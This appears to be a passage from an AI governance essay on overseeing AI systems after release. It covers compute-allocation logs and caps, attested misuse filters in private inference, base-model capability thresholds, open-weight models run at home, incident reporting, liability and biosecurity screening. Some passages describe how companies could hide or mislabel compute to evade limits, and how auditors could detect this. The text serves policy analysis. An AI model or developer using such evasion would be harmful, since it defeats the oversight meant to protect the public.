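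Privacy technology may make content checks even harder. Miller (2026), in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, reports that OpenAI is testing a service that encrypts each prompt and sends it to a protected machine, where only the code running there can read it. The hardware certifies which code is running. A provider could perhaps include a misuse filter in that code and let auditors confirm that it is there, without anyone reading the prompts.

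### An account of all a company's computing

Developers could also account for all the computing they use. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the amount and allocation of computing among the few things about AI development that outsiders could verify now or soon. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes a detailed system for doing this.

Each company would log every job run on its chips. For each job, the log would include who started it, when it ran, which chips it used, how many chip-hours it took, and whether it was research, inference for customers, inference for the company's own staff, or monitoring. For inference, the log would also include the model, the number of tokens, and whether the results are used in training.

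The company converts different chips into a common unit and sorts the jobs by whether they help to make AI more capable. It publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and an independent auditor checks them. Dean and Larsen's example looks like this:

| Use of computing | Share |
| --- | --- |
| Research and development that improves capabilities | 64% |
| Inference for customers that later feeds into training | 2% |
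| Other inference for customers | 19% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% |
| Other research and development | 4% |
| Idle | 7% |

The aim is to slow AI development by limiting the share that goes to capabilities, which is 66% here if the second row is included. In a blog version, Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year. They say they published quickly and aren't very confident in any particular detail. The log could be useful for oversight even without a cap.

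It works well for one kind of learning after release. When a company trains its model on customers' sessions, as Cursor does, the sessions go into the second row and the training goes into the first. If every customer's copy learned from every token, the training would be hard to overlook, because training on a token takes about three times as much computation as generating or reading it.

Learning through saved notes would probably be logged as ordinary service, because nothing feeds into training. Dean and Larsen's definition also includes uses "similar" to training, so an auditor might put a large shared library of agent skills in the second row, but a company could easily disagree. The log would record only how much computation went into learning, not whether the network assistant had learned to break into networks.

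A company could also hide or mislabel its computing. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that nearly any limit on AI development needs this kind of account, because a company could otherwise use unmonitored chips to break the limit. Auditors must check both that the visible chips do what the company reports and that the company has no others. Dean and Larsen concede that their basic version isn't robust enough for this but think extra measures could keep the error to about 6%. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) explores one such check, which uses the electric current that chips draw to detect training on chips declared for inference.

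Casper, Bailey and Schreier, in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, warn that ambiguous accounting rules create loopholes, and that badly designed ones can discourage companies from reducing risks. Dean and Larsen's log avoids the second problem in part by listing misuse classifiers separately, so that monitoring more doesn't make a company look more dangerous.

### Whether the base model is still the limit

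Attention to companies and running systems might be misplaced if the underlying model still determines what a system can do. Most impressive systems built around models have used frontier or near-frontier models. Extra inference didn't help earlier models much until developers used reinforcement learning to make them better at long reasoning. If a weak model can't become dangerous whatever anyone adds to it, regulators could concentrate on the strong ones.

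Goemans and colleagues accept much of this. But they argue that because the models available to everyone keep improving, a growing number of people can reach a dangerous level of capability by adding to them, even if the most capable systems always depend on frontier models.

Suppose a system becomes dangerous at 100 points on some scale of ability, and the best additions raise a model's score by 20 points. Then only models that score at least 80 can be made dangerous. If the best freely available model scores 75 this year, overseeing the few companies with stronger models is enough. If it scores 85 next year, anyone who can download it and copy the additions can build a dangerous system, even though the model alone is still well below 100. The base model therefore limits what additions can achieve, but a regulator has to set the threshold for models below the level it considers dangerous,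 and lower it as additions improve.

### Outside any large company

Suppose Larch publishes its model's weights. At four bits per parameter, they take up 25 gigabytes and fit on one of the larger graphics cards sold to gamers. When someone runs the model at home, no cloud provider checks their identity and no company logs what they do. *Beyond Training* concludes that only controls on the chips themselves could then replace these checks, and those controls would be hard to apply to graphics cards that millions of people already own.

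Governments could restrict who may possess or use such models. Ball and Ramakrishnan think this might become necessary if very dangerous abilities spread widely, but they worry about personal liberty and doubt that restrictions would work for long without close international cooperation.

Incident reporting could at least reveal that something had gone wrong. California, New York and Illinois have all passed frontier AI laws that provide for it, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California also requires a channel for the public to report critical safety incidents, according to a California Legislature analysis (2025), so a neighbor or a security researcher could report a case that no company knew about. But the law is written around frontier models and their developers, and the state would have to widen it to cover Larch's model properly. Many reports would also come only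 after the harm had occurred.

Liability doesn't depend on compute or company size, because ordinary negligence law already requires people to take reasonable care. The threat of liability could discourage Larch from publishing a dangerous model, but someone who runs the model at home is harder to deter.

That leaves societal resilience, which means making society better able to prevent, withstand and recover from attacks and accidents. Goemans and colleagues give the example of companies that make DNA to order. The US government's AI Action Plan requires researchers with federal funding to use suppliers that screen orders carefully. Screening can stop someone from obtaining a dangerous virus even if an unknown AI system helped to plan the attack. It works only if suppliers elsewhere also screen orders, because a terrorist will look for a supplier that doesn't.

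To defend against cyberattacks, Ball and Ramakrishnan recommend investing heavily in protecting critical infrastructure, partly by using frontier models, which are likely to be especially good at defense. A hospital could use such a model to find flaws in its old servers, but it would also need money and staff to fix them, and many hospitals have too little of both.
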